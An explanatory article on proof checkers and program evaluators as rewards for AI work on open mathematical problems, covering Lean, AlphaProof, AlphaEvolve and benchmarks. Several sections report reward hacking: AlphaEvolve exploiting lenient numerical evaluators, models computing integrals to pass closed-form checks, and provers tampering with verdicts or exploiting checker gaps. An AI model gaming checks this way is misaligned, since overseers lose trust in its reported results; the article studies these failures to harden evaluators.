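# Proof checkers as reward signals for open mathematical problems

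## What a proof checker can and cannot reward

A proof checker is a program that reads a mathematical proof in a formal language and tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Mathematicians and computer scientists built these programs to catch errors in long arguments. AI researchers now also use them to supply rewards in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system makes many attempts, receives a number for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained this way on competition mathematics. Researchers now apply the same idea to open problems, which no mathematician has yet solved.

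The usual way of computing a reward does not work for open problems. When a question has a known answer, a short program compares the system's answer with the answer key and gives a reward of 1 if they match. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) built the benchmark in *FrontierMath Erdős* from 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, so there is no answer key for them. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, has been open since 1742. A system that answers "yes" may well be right, but nobody can reward it for being right without knowing whether the conjecture is true.

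The obvious substitutes are weak. Expert referees can judge a written argument, but not the millions of attempts made during training. A language model can judge that many, but Hubert and colleagues count such judges among the systems that nobody can fully trust. They also mention work that rewards an answer for agreeing with the majority of answers, even when the majority is wrong.

A better approach is to reward certificates instead of answers. A certificate is a finite piece of data that establishes an answer and that a program can check. For example, the pair (83, 97) certifies that 8051 is not prime, since 83 × 97 = 8051, and whoever writes the checking program doesn't need to know the factors beforehand. Some open problems have certificates of this sort, such as a graph or a polynomial with a required property, and a program written for the specific problem, called an evaluator, can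 score them. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes would certify that, but no single number could show that the conjecture is true. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, and for these the certificate has to be the proof itself, written in a language that a program can check.

### The reward and its limits

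Let s be a formal statement, that is, a mathematical question in the checker's language, and let p be the file that the prover (the AI system that looks for proofs) submits. The reward is then

**R(s, p) = 1** if the checker accepts p as a proof of s, and **R(s, p) = 0** otherwise.

This definition does not refer to the answer, so a computer can evaluate R while s is still open, which is why the method is attractive.

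The definition also gives no credit for partial progress. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, call the evaluation of formal proofs "inherently binary". A file with forty correct lemmas and one gap earns 0, the same as an empty file. Researchers can add other terms to the reward. AlphaProof, for instance, receives −1 for every proof step, which favours short proofs. But only the checker's verdict determines whether an attempt has succeeded.

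R also gives credit only for the statement that somebody set in advance. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark gives no credit to a system that shows a conjecture to imply a famous open problem such as the Collatz conjecture, although mathematicians would often regard such a result as the definitive word on the original conjecture. A checker could verify the implication, but someone would first have to write it down as a target.

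### Truth, provability, discovery and acceptance

It is easy to slide from "the checker accepted the file" to "the conjecture is true", and usually the slide does no harm. There are four separate claims here, though, and they can come apart:

- **s is true.** For Goldbach's conjecture, every even number above 2 really is a sum of two primes. This is a fact about numbers, whatever anyone can show.
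- **s is provable.** Some finite chain of permitted steps leads from the axioms to s, even if nobody ever writes it down.
- **Someone has found a proof.** A person or a machine has such a chain in hand.
- **The checker has accepted a file.** A particular program on a particular computer has returned a positive verdict.

The reward R measures whether somebody has a proof of s. If the checker is sound, meaning that it accepts no proof of a false statement, a reward of 1 is strong evidence that s is true, that s is provable and that somebody has a proof. Soundness in turn requires that the axioms lead to no falsehoods.

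We learn much less from a reward of 0, because R returns it in several different cases. The statement may be false. It may also be true but unprovable from the axioms. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931, which Rosser sharpened in 1936, implies that any consistent list of axioms that a program can generate, and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, leaves some statements independent, meaning that the axioms neither prove nor refute them. Either such a statement or its negation is true, so some truths have no proof from those axioms. A proof may also exist that the prover did not find. Or the prover may have had a correct argument but failed to write it in the formal language, which Adamczewski and Bloom regard as a serious limitation of their own benchmark.

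### Checking a proof and searching for one

A proof checker goes through a proof from beginning to end, testing whether some rule permits each step. The rules are explicit enough that this requires no judgement or new ideas, though a long proof may take a long time to check.

In principle, a simple procedure can find a proof of s if one exists. It lists every string of characters in order of length, runs the checker on each, and stops at the first one the checker accepts. Each check has a time limit, which the procedure raises on each pass through the strings, so that no single string holds up the rest. Since a proof is a finite string, the procedure eventually reaches it, but this can take impractically long. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000, and a proof of 1,000 characters would be very short by the standards of research mathematics. A trained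 prover is valuable because it tries promising strings first.

If s has no proof, the procedure runs forever, and its failure so far never shows that further search is useless. No program can provide a stopping rule by computing, for each statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof, if it has one. Such a program could also test every string up to that length and so decide whether any given statement has a proof, which the 1936 results of Church and Turing rule out for axioms strong enough for arithmetic.

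The asymmetry is useful to anyone who wants to train a prover, because only the checking has to be reliable. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the checker that most of the systems here use, relates this to the "de Bruijn criterion". A proof assistant meets the criterion if it produces its proofs in a small core language, so that a reader can ignore possible bugs in the search and rely on a small program, the kernel, to check the result. A university course text, *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, describes the division of labour as "the tactic engine proposes; the kernel disposes". A neural network that is wrong most of the time can replace the tactic engine. Its mistakes waste computing time but, so long as the checker is sound, never produce an accepted proof of something false.

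Nobody knows whether an open conjecture s is true. If the checker rewards only proofs of s, and s is false, a prover can search forever without reward, even where a short refutation exists. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore accept a proof of either s or its negation, ¬s, so the prover succeeds if R(s, p) = 1 or R(¬s, p) = 1. Similarly, in AlphaProof's training, the software randomly chooses whether the system should try to prove or disprove the statement in each attempt.

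Rewarding a proof of either s or ¬s does not give the prover an easy way to earn the reward. If the axioms are consistent, s and ¬s cannot both have proofs, so a sound checker will accept a proof of at most one of them. A long unsuccessful search for a proof does not count as a disproof. To disprove a claim about all numbers, the prover must prove that a counterexample exists. Given unlimited time, searching for both proofs settles every question that the axioms settle. It cannot settle statements independent of the axioms, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that one of their conjectures could in principle be independent.

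### Lean, by way of one theorem

The checker in most of this work belongs to Lean, a proof assistant, which is software in which people write statements and proofs as code and have a machine check them. ZIB's *tech getting started* (2024), a guide from the Zuse Institute Berlin, introduces it with the theorem that the sum of two even integers is even. With slightly different names, the unproved version looks like this:

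```lean
import Mathlib

theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  sorry
```

The first line loads Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and theorems. The theorem then introduces two integers, m and n, and the assumptions that m is even (hm) and that n is even (hn). The claim, Even (m + n), follows the colon. The proof should come after "by", but this file has only sorry there, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean will process the file without an error, although the theorem has not been proved. Tsoukalas and colleagues give their system its tasks in this form, and the system has to return the file with the same theorem and no sorry.

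Here is a finished proof:

```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  use a + b
  rw [ha, hb]
  ring
```

Mathlib defines "m is even" to mean that m = a + a for some integer a. The first line of the proof gets such an a from the assumption hm, along with the equation m = a + a, which it names ha. The second line does the same for n with an integer b. Showing that m + n is even requires an integer that equals m + n when doubled, and the third line gives a + b. This leaves the equation m + n = (a + b) + (a + b) to prove. The fourth line replaces m with a + a and n with b + b, and the last line, ring, proves the resulting identity by ordinary algebra.

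Each of these lines is a tactic, a command that carries out one or more steps of a proof. Lean keeps a list of goals still to prove, each tactic changes the list, and the proof is complete when the list is empty. AlphaProof reads the current goals and assumptions as text and proposes the next tactic. Some tactics do more than others. Mathematics in Lean's *Introduction* proves a similar fact about even numbers with four small tactics, then by introducing the variables and calling Lean's simplifier, which finds the details automatically.

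A powerful tactic is a complicated program, and complicated programs have bugs. Lean copes with this by making every tactic produce a proof term, a complete record of the argument in Lean's core language, which a much smaller program called the kernel then checks. Hubert and colleagues illustrate the idea with the theorem that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". In Lean's logic a proof of "P and Q" is a pair, consisting of a proof of P and a proof of Q. A proof of the theorem is therefore a function that takes such a pair and returns it in the opposite order:

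```lean
fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩
```

Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense, and a proof as an object of that type. Lean's kernel works out the proof's type and accepts the proof if that type matches the statement under Lean's rules of computation. The check is the same whether a mathematician, a tactic or a language model produced the proof.

Mathlib affects the reward through its definitions and its theorems. It defines many of the terms used in the statements, so the meaning of sum_of_evens depends on how Mathlib defines Even. A prover can also cite Mathlib's theorems, but if an argument relies on a standard result that Mathlib lacks, the prover must first prove that result in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that this may take more work than the argument itself.

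Proofs in Lean normally use at most three axioms beyond the basic rules of the logic. The first, propext, states that two propositions are equal if each implies the other. The second, Quot.sound, makes related objects equal in a quotient, which is a type formed by treating them as the same, as clock arithmetic treats 1 and 13. The third, Classical.choice, gives an object of any type known to be nonempty. Together they allow ordinary mathematical reasoning, including the law of excluded middle (for every proposition P, either P or not P).

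Lean can use the law of excluded middle to prove "Goldbach's conjecture is true or it is false" in one line. That proof rightly earns no reward, because the reward requires a proof of either the conjecture or its negation.

Users can also declare their own axioms, and Lean does not check that these are true. *Axioms*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, declares a false axiom and derives 2 = 5 from it in one line. The word `sorry` also relies on an axiom, `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement. Lean tracks the axioms each theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems, and the command `#print axioms` lists them.

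So "the checker accepts p as a proof of s" has to mean that the submitted theorem is s itself, with every definition in it unchanged, that the kernel accepts the proof term, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. Adamczewski and Bloom impose all of these conditions and permit only the three standard axioms. AlphaProof's final check also permits only those three.

### The chain from problem to reward

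A researcher who wants to reward the solution of an open problem has to get from a question in a mathematician's head or in a paper to a number in a training program. The reward depends on every step along the way: stating the intended problem formally, proving that statement, checking the proof, and converting the checker's result into a reward.

| Link | What can go wrong | Effect on the reward |
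|---|---|---|
| Intended problem to formal statement | The Lean statement does not express the question | 1 for settling a different question |
| Formal statement to proof | The prover finds no proof, or cannot write its argument in Lean | 0, although a proof may exist |
| Proof to checker | The checker has a bug, or runs out of time | 1 for an invalid proof, or 0 for a valid one |
| Checker to reward | The surrounding program misreads the verdict, or the prover tampers with it | 1 without a genuine acceptance |

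The kernel cannot catch errors at the first link. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means, and the kernel checks only the proof. If someone wants a theorem about all integers but writes one about positive integers, the kernel will accept a valid proof of the theorem as written. Catching this error, called misformalization, requires a reader who understands both the mathematics and the Lean code. Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts compare the Lean statement with the original conjecture after each success on an Erdős problem.

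The method works best at the second link, where ordinary mathematical mistakes occur. If a proof contains a false lemma or misses a case, the checker rejects it, and the prover receives a reward of 0 and can try again. The only harms are lost time and the lack of reward for arguments that are correct but not formalized.

The third link depends on software. The Lean reference manual recommends a tool called Comparator for high-risk settings and lists what a user must still assume after running it. Lean's logic must be sound and the kernel must implement it correctly, since a kernel bug could let through a proof of a false statement. Comparator's own code must work, and so must the sandbox, the sealed environment in which it builds the submitted file. The sandbox is needed because Lean files can run arbitrary programs while Lean processes them. The last assumption, that the trusted statement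 was written without error, belongs to the first link.

The sandbox also matters for the fourth link, in which a program reads the checker's verdict and turns it into a number. If the prover can write to the files this program reads, or can point it to a different theorem, the number no longer reflects the verdict.

Wrongly rejecting a valid proof loses the prover one reward, but wrongly accepting an invalid one does more harm, because training then makes the prover more likely to produce that kind of file again. Exploiting a flaw that a human mathematician might never encounter by accident can become the easiest way to score. Raising the measured reward without doing the task it was meant to measure is called reward hacking. The Lean manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user, and it puts unreviewed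 AI-generated proofs in the malicious group.

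## Problems whose answer is an object that a program can score

A formal proof earns the full reward or nothing, but some open problems ask for an object, and a program can often grade objects by degrees. Suppose a problem asks how large a quantity f can be among objects that meet certain conditions, such as the number of points in a set that avoids some pattern. An evaluator for this problem computes

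**E(x) = f(x)** if the object x meets the conditions, and **E(x) = −∞** if it does not.

Every object with a finite score proves that the maximum is at least that score. An object that beats the published record is a new result once a correct program has checked it. If the question is whether an object of some kind exists, the evaluator only tests for the required properties.

The approach suits problems where an object is hard to find but easy to check. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) call this combination the "generator-verifier gap" in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*. Somebody must be able to write the object down in full, and a computer must be able to test it in a reasonable time. It also helps if near misses score better than attempts that are far off, because a search can then improve in small steps.

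### Two objects that a reader can check

The cap-set problem has a very wide gap of this kind. Its points are the strings of n digits in which every digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if, in each position, their digits are all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of points that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one in dimension n. In dimension 2, the points 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. The line through 00 and 11 has 22 as its third point, which is not in the set, and the lines through the other five pairs also have their third points outside the set.

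FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system described in a paper that *Nature* published online in December 2023, found a cap set of 512 points in dimension 8, larger than any known before. For each pair of points in the set, a program can compute the only third point that would complete a line and check that it is not in the set. If the pair has digits a and b in some position, the third point has the digit −(a + b) modulo 3 there. There are 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 pairs, and checking them all takes a laptop about a second. Finding the set is much harder, because there are more than 10⁷⁷⁸ ways to choose 512 of the 3⁸ = 6,561 points in the space.

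A counterexample to a general conjecture can be just as easy to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of n complex numbers into another list of n by applying polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how it stretches volume near each point. Ott-Heinrich Keller's 1939 form of the conjecture states that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map has a polynomial inverse. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner were among the mathematicians who published proofs with subtle errors.

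In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a map in three variables that refutes the conjecture. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the post. With names for the three outputs, the map is:

- F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader has two things to check. One is that the map sends two different points to the same place, which rules out an inverse of any kind. Cook, in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, gives a suitable pair. At (0, 0, −1/4), F₁ is −1/4 and the other two outputs are 0. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and the outputs are:

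- F₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- F₂ = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- F₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The reader must also check that the determinant is constant. At the origin, the partial derivatives of F₁, F₂ and F₃ with respect to x, y and z form the rows (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and the determinant of that matrix is −2. Checking a few more points would not prove that it is −2 everywhere. To prove that, the reader or a computer algebra system has to expand the determinant as a polynomial and see that every term containing x, y or z cancels, which Cook calls a tedious but simple exercise.

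Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also verified the map in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant unrelated to Lean. They report that Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable, an Anthropic language model, with work that led to the map. Leaving any extra variables unchanged extends the counterexample to every dimension above 3, so only dimension 2 remains open.

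It is easy to write down a polynomial map that sends two different points to the same point, or one whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. Nobody found a map with both properties until 87 years after Keller's paper.

### Evolving a program that makes the object

FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, search for an object by changing a program that outputs it. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the problem of finding a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible but no triangles or cycles of length four. The traditional approach starts from a random graph and makes changes to the graph itself, adding or removing an edge whenever that improves the score. Many of the best objects have a short description in code, while most of the messy graphs in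 which edge-by-edge search gets stuck do not, so searching among programs favours structured solutions.

The loop runs as follows:

1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program (the seed) and an evaluator.
2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model writes altered versions of them, called mutations.
4. The evaluator runs each new program and scores the object it produces.
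5. The system adds the valid, high-scoring programs to its stored population and returns to step 2.

If the system kept only the best program, the population would soon consist of minor variants of one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two ways AlphaEvolve can avoid this. It can divide the population into islands that evolve largely separately. It can also use MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one, even if another type scores higher overall.

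FunSearch and AlphaEvolve use the score only to choose which programs to keep and include in later prompts. Neither retrains the language model on the score, so the method is selection by reward, not reinforcement learning. AlphaProof Nexus, by Tsoukalas and colleagues, applies evolutionary search to proofs.

In FunSearch's cap-set runs, the language model wrote only one short function, which gave every point a priority. A fixed program then went through the points in order of priority and added each one that did not complete a line. Whatever the function did, the result was a cap set, so the evaluator only had to count its points. AlphaEvolve allows much larger programs and slower tests, as a comparison that Georgiev and colleagues reproduce shows:

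| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function, up to 10–20 lines of Python | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines in any language |
| Evaluation | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on accelerators |
| Language-model samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small; larger ones bring no benefit | Benefits from the strongest available |
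| Score | One measure | Several measures at once |

For most of their problems, Georgiev and colleagues evolved programs that search for the object instead of producing it directly. Each program is given the best object found so far and a fixed time to run, such as 100 seconds. Its score is the score of the best object it finds in that time. One slow call to a language model can therefore lead to a search through millions of candidates that uses little compute. Programs that search broadly may do best at first, and programs that make small refinements may do best later. The final record often comes from several different programs, each improving on the previous one's result.

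The highest-scoring programs in this search mode are hard to interpret, although mathematicians can still study the object itself. In what the team calls generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve has to write one program that constructs an object for any size n, and the evaluator averages the program's scores over many values of n. This is harder, but a program that works at every tested size may contain a pattern that a mathematician can prove for all sizes.

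### The results on 67 problems

Georgiev and colleagues, who include the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. Some already had solutions and served as tests, while others were open. Most could be restated as finding the best bound on some number. The paper's overall count is verbal: AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several. A few of the results give an idea of the range:

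| Problem | Best known before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Unit spheres that can touch a central unit sphere in dimension 11 (more is better) | 592 | 593 |
| Side of a cube that holds 11 unit cubes (less is better) | 2.9121 | 2.8945 |
| (Size of B)² / n, for a set B of integers whose differences include 1 to n (less is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |
| Exponent for how far the differences of two sets can outnumber their sums (more is better) | 1.14465 | 1.1584 |
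| Smallest distance between 200 points on a sphere (more is better) | 0.26099 | 0.26082 |
| Length of a sequence of +1s and −1s whose sums over terms d, 2d, …, kd stay between −2 and 2 (more is better) | 1,160 | 380 |

Some of the improvements beat weak records. Other mathematicians soon raised the exponent in the fourth row to 1.173077 with methods closer to the original ones, and Georgiev and colleagues accept that experts could probably have matched some of their results by traditional means. Other improvements have held up better. On a problem about how a function overlaps with its own mirror image, AlphaEvolve lowered an upper bound from 1.50992 to 1.5032, and Damek Davis could not improve on it in a thorough study of other optimization methods.

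The experiments were also cheap. On that overlap problem, the cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run a small language model many times, and model use cost a few US dollars in total. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source version of the loop that matches or beats the reported results of Google's AlphaEvolve on 5 of 9 benchmarks.

Human advice made a large difference, at least with the models of 2025. AlphaEvolve could not improve the record in the third row of the table until the team showed it code for a known construction, Singer difference sets. Its ±1 sequences reached length 200 without help, and 380 only after a hint to try multiplicative or nearly multiplicative functions. In another experiment, telling the system that a construction of a certain size existed was enough for it to find one. Georgiev and colleagues say preparation usually took at most a few hours per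 problem, but preparation is only part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and scoring rules that led it to valid solutions.

AlphaEvolve found no counterexamples to the conjectures of Sidorenko, Crouzeix, Schmeisser, Borcea or Duchi, or to a question of Erdős and Gyárfás about cycles in graphs. These failed searches are weak evidence that the conjectures hold. Georgiev and colleagues judge that the system is best at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody has had time to look for, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a new insight.

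AlphaEvolve's apparent failure on one problem led mathematicians to discover their own mistake. They believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants made a certain inequality true for every polynomial of a given degree, and they asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all the other pairs. It found none that ruled out some pairs just outside the expected region. The mathematicians then noticed that they had overlooked the effect of the problem's condition that the polynomial's roots sum to zero. They conjectured two corrected inequalities, which Tang later proved.

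### How searches exploit a lenient evaluator

Evolutionary search is prone to reward hacking wherever the evaluator departs from the problem, and Georgiev and colleagues report several cases.

The first problem they attempted asks for a function that overlaps strongly with every copy of itself shifted by between 0 and 1. Measuring the overlap requires integrals, which their evaluator approximated numerically. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the approximation and scored impossibly well. For example, suppose an evaluator estimates an integral from 0 to 1 by averaging the function's values at 1,000 evenly spaced points. A function that equals 1 at those points and 0 everywhere else would appear to have an integral of 1, although its true integral is 0.

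To fix this, they recommend allowing only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width. For such a function, the overlap is piecewise linear in the shift, so its minimum occurs at one of finitely many shifts, and a program can compute the value at each without approximating an integral. This restriction makes the set of candidates smaller. Step functions can approximate other functions, but they may need many steps. AlphaEvolve's best result in a related problem used 50,000.

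A more instructive exploit involved no numerical error. The problem asks for the smallest possible triangle density in a large graph with a given edge density. Alexander Razborov had already solved it, so the team used it as a test. AlphaEvolve supplied 100 graphs, each giving a point on a plot of triangle density against edge density. The evaluator joined neighbouring points with straight lines and rewarded a small area under them. AlphaEvolve achieved a smaller area than the true solution allows.

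The flaw was that the evaluator joined points with straight lines. The minimum triangle density is 0 at an edge density of 1/2 and 2/9 at an edge density of 2/3. Halfway between, at 7/12, the straight line gives 1/9, or about 0.111, but Razborov's formula gives a true minimum of about 0.119. The true curve lies above the line, so the evaluator gave credit for graphs that do not exist, and AlphaEvolve selected points that maximized this credit.

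The team replaced the lines with a conservative rule. As the edge density rises, the minimum triangle density never falls, and it never rises more than three times as fast. Each graph therefore limits the curve from above with a horizontal line to its left and a line of slope 3 to its right. The evaluator then measured the area below all these limits, which is never smaller than the true area, and AlphaEvolve converged to the correct solution. Between points, the rule is much less precise than the lines were. With only the two graphs above, it gives an upper limit of 2/9 (about 0.222) at edge density 7/12, nearly twice the true value, and lowering that limit takes many more graphs.

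The team noticed this exploit because Razborov's theorem proves that the score was impossible. An open problem may have no such theorem, and a score slightly better than is actually possible could look like a modest new record.

### Repairs and what they cost

Some conditions must hold at infinitely many points, but an evaluator can test only finitely many. One of the 67 problems concerns polynomials whose coefficients are all +1 or −1, and part of it is to find how small the maximum of |p(z)| can be on the unit circle. Georgiev and colleagues sampled each polynomial on a grid and rechecked the finished constructions on finer grids. A finer grid makes the evaluator less likely to miss a peak, but it can still miss one.

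A standard inequality can. Let p have degree n, let M be its true maximum on the circle, and let M_K be the largest value among K evenly spaced samples. Bernstein's inequality states that p changes at a rate of at most nM along the circle. Every point lies within a distance π/K of a sample, so M ≤ M_K + πnM/K. Rearranging gives

**M ≤ M_K / (1 − πn/K)**, provided that K is larger than πn.

An evaluator that reports the right-hand side may give a polynomial a worse score than it deserves, but never a better one. For degree 100 and 10,000 samples, the reported value is about 3.2% above the largest sample, which may be more than the difference between successive records. Using a million samples reduces the gap to 0.03% but takes a hundred times as much computation.

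Rounding also creates a gap between the computed score and the exact one. Computers normally store about 16 significant digits of a number and discard the rest. Exact rational arithmetic avoids this loss by keeping every number as a fraction, but the numerators and denominators can grow very long. For a problem about where a function changes sign, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that rounded with a slower one that used exact fractions. For a related problem on packing spheres, they needed extended precision and exact fractions just to define the evaluator.

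Requiring exact scoring can also restrict the problem. In experiments on how often n points and m lines can meet, the team allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slope and intercept, because deciding whether a point lies on a line requires exact arithmetic. Some arrangements cannot exist on such a grid, so the search could not find them.

Interval arithmetic is a compromise between rounding and exact fractions. A program stores a lower and an upper limit for each number and rounds outwards at every step, so the true value always lies between them. For problems about spreading points evenly over a sphere, the team accepted any arrangement with an error below 10⁻⁸. They call these arrangements high-precision candidates and suggest that future work use Arb, an interval-arithmetic library, to prove that an exact solution lies nearby.

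Sometimes a little mathematics removes the rounding problem altogether. In the search for 593 spheres around a central one, the evaluator penalized overlaps between the spheres, and AlphaEvolve reduced the total penalty to a tiny number that was not exactly zero. Simple results can turn such an arrangement into an exact one. One result of this kind goes as follows. Suppose that a list of non-zero vectors has the property that the distance between any two is at least as large as the length of the longest vector. Then for any two of them, x and y,

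2x·y = |x|² + |y|² − |x − y|² ≤ min(|x|², |y|²) ≤ |x||y|.

The cosine of the angle between them is therefore at most 1/2, so the angle is at least 60°, the minimum at which two spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. If the property still holds after the approximate solution is rounded to large whole numbers, a program can verify it for all 593 × 592 / 2 = 175,528 pairs with integer arithmetic.

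Other repairs block a particular trick. Seven infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another, and AlphaEvolve found such an arrangement to within an error of about 10⁻²³. The team required all contacts to lie inside a cube of side 100 to prevent the search from exploiting rounding errors with nearly parallel cylinders. In a problem about convex polygons, dividing the error by the square of the shortest side removed the benefit of pushing corners together. Such rules depend on someone foreseeing the trick, and the cube would also exclude a valid solution with a contact outside it.

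If a search uses a fast, lenient evaluator and only the winner gets a strict check, the published claim is protected, but the search may use all its computing time on objects that the strict check would reject. Provers trained on Lean's verdict have similarly exploited gaps around the checker.

### Where object-scoring stops

Two recent benchmarks consist mainly of open problems whose answers a program can score. Wang and colleagues built HorizonMath, which has 113 problems in its current version; Adamczewski and Bloom count 101, presumably in an earlier version. Ten of the 113 are already solved and are used for calibration. The others require a closed-form expression for some number, an improvement on a published bound, or an object that nobody has yet found. The best model tested, GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, solved 13 problems, seven of which were calibration problems. The other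 six solutions were new results, which experts in the relevant fields verified.

Four of the six are closed forms, and there the automatic check is only numerical. One problem gives an integral worth about 1.77425 and asks for an exact expression. The model's answer was

Γ(1/4)² / (8√π) + Γ(3/4)² / √π,

where Γ is a standard function that extends factorials to other numbers. HorizonMath accepts an expression that agrees with a reference value to 20 digits, or fewer where the reference is less precise. This one agrees to 140, and Wang and colleagues also give a derivation. Without a derivation, they regard an accepted closed form as a strong conjecture.

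Two numbers can agree to many digits without being equal. For example, e^(π√163) is 262537412640768743.99999999999925…, which rounds to the whole number 262537412640768744 at 20 significant digits. Coincidences this close are rare, and computing more digits exposes them, but agreement to any fixed number of digits doesn't rule them out.

A model can also pass the numerical test without finding a closed form, by writing code that computes the integral numerically and returning the result as its answer. HorizonMath forbids this and uses a language model to screen answers for forbidden operations. It flagged 50 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex coding tool that had passed the numerical test, and 43 from GPT-5.4 Pro. The score therefore depends partly on the screening model, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may miss subtle loopholes and reject legitimate answers.

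The other benchmark, Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems, uses a program written specifically for each problem. Adamczewski and Bloom say it has 50 problems and note that its rules allow programs that supply strong numerical evidence short of a proof. They describe the programs as laborious to write and prone to error. They are defending a rival format, but Adamczewski also works at Epoch AI. In July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because their verifiers "would not detect correct solutions with high enough fidelity". This is the opposite fault to the exploits above, because such a verifier can reject correct work, and a search then gets no reward for finding it.

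Even a perfect evaluator can only confirm a solution, not show that none exists. HorizonMath asks for three Latin squares of order 10, which are 10 × 10 grids where each digit from 0 to 9 appears once in every row and column. Any two of the three must also produce all 100 ordered pairs of digits when laid on top of each other. A program can check a proposed triple almost instantly, but nobody knows whether one exists. If none does, every attempt will fail, and the evaluator has no way to give credit for the correct answer, which is that there is no such triple. Both benchmarks knowingly include problems that may have no solution of the required kind.

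The same limit applies to records. The arrangement of 593 spheres in dimension 11 shows that the maximum is at least 593. The best proven upper bound is 868, and Georgiev and colleagues could not use AlphaEvolve to lower it, because an upper bound is a claim about every possible arrangement.

Finite examples can even be misleading. The team used AlphaEvolve to look for sets of N numbers, modulo a prime, that have few different sums and few different products. For primes near 10⁹, it found sets that did slightly better than N^(3/2), the best growth rate established for large N. After closer analysis, the team concluded that the advantage came from the sets being relatively small and would become negligible as they grew. The evaluator had scored the examples correctly, but the problem concerns what happens as N tends to infinity.

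Generalizer mode can overcome this for some problems, provided somebody then proves that the pattern holds. For Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction of a finite space, AlphaEvolve produced a construction in dimension 3 that appeared to work for an infinite family of primes. Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, derived and proved a formula for the construction's size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In dimension 4, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

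Wang and colleagues avoided formal proofs because they are hard to scale, but they suggest adding Lean to HorizonMath so that it can include the many open problems that require a general proof from the start. Someone would first have to state each theorem correctly in Lean.

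## Writing an open problem as a formal statement

Stating an open problem in Lean is riskier than stating a known theorem. When people formalize a known proof, they usually discover any flaw in the statement because some step fails. An open problem has no known proof to test the statement against.

Many attempts on open problems take their statements from Formal Conjectures, a public collection that Google DeepMind released in May 2025 and outside contributors have helped extend. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes how the statements are written and what has gone wrong.

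### From question to Lean

A careful formalization involves six tasks:

1. Settle what the question means. Find the original source, compare later versions, and decide how to read words such as "density" or "subgraph".
2. Choose the definitions. Use Mathlib's where they exist and write the rest.
3. Write the hypotheses and quantifiers, and look at the smallest cases, such as zero, the empty set or a graph with one vertex.
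4. If the problem asks for a number or a yes or no, decide how the prover will supply it.
5. Test the statement by proving simple consequences, and by trying both to prove and to refute the statement itself.
6. Ask someone who knows the field and Lean to compare the result with the original.

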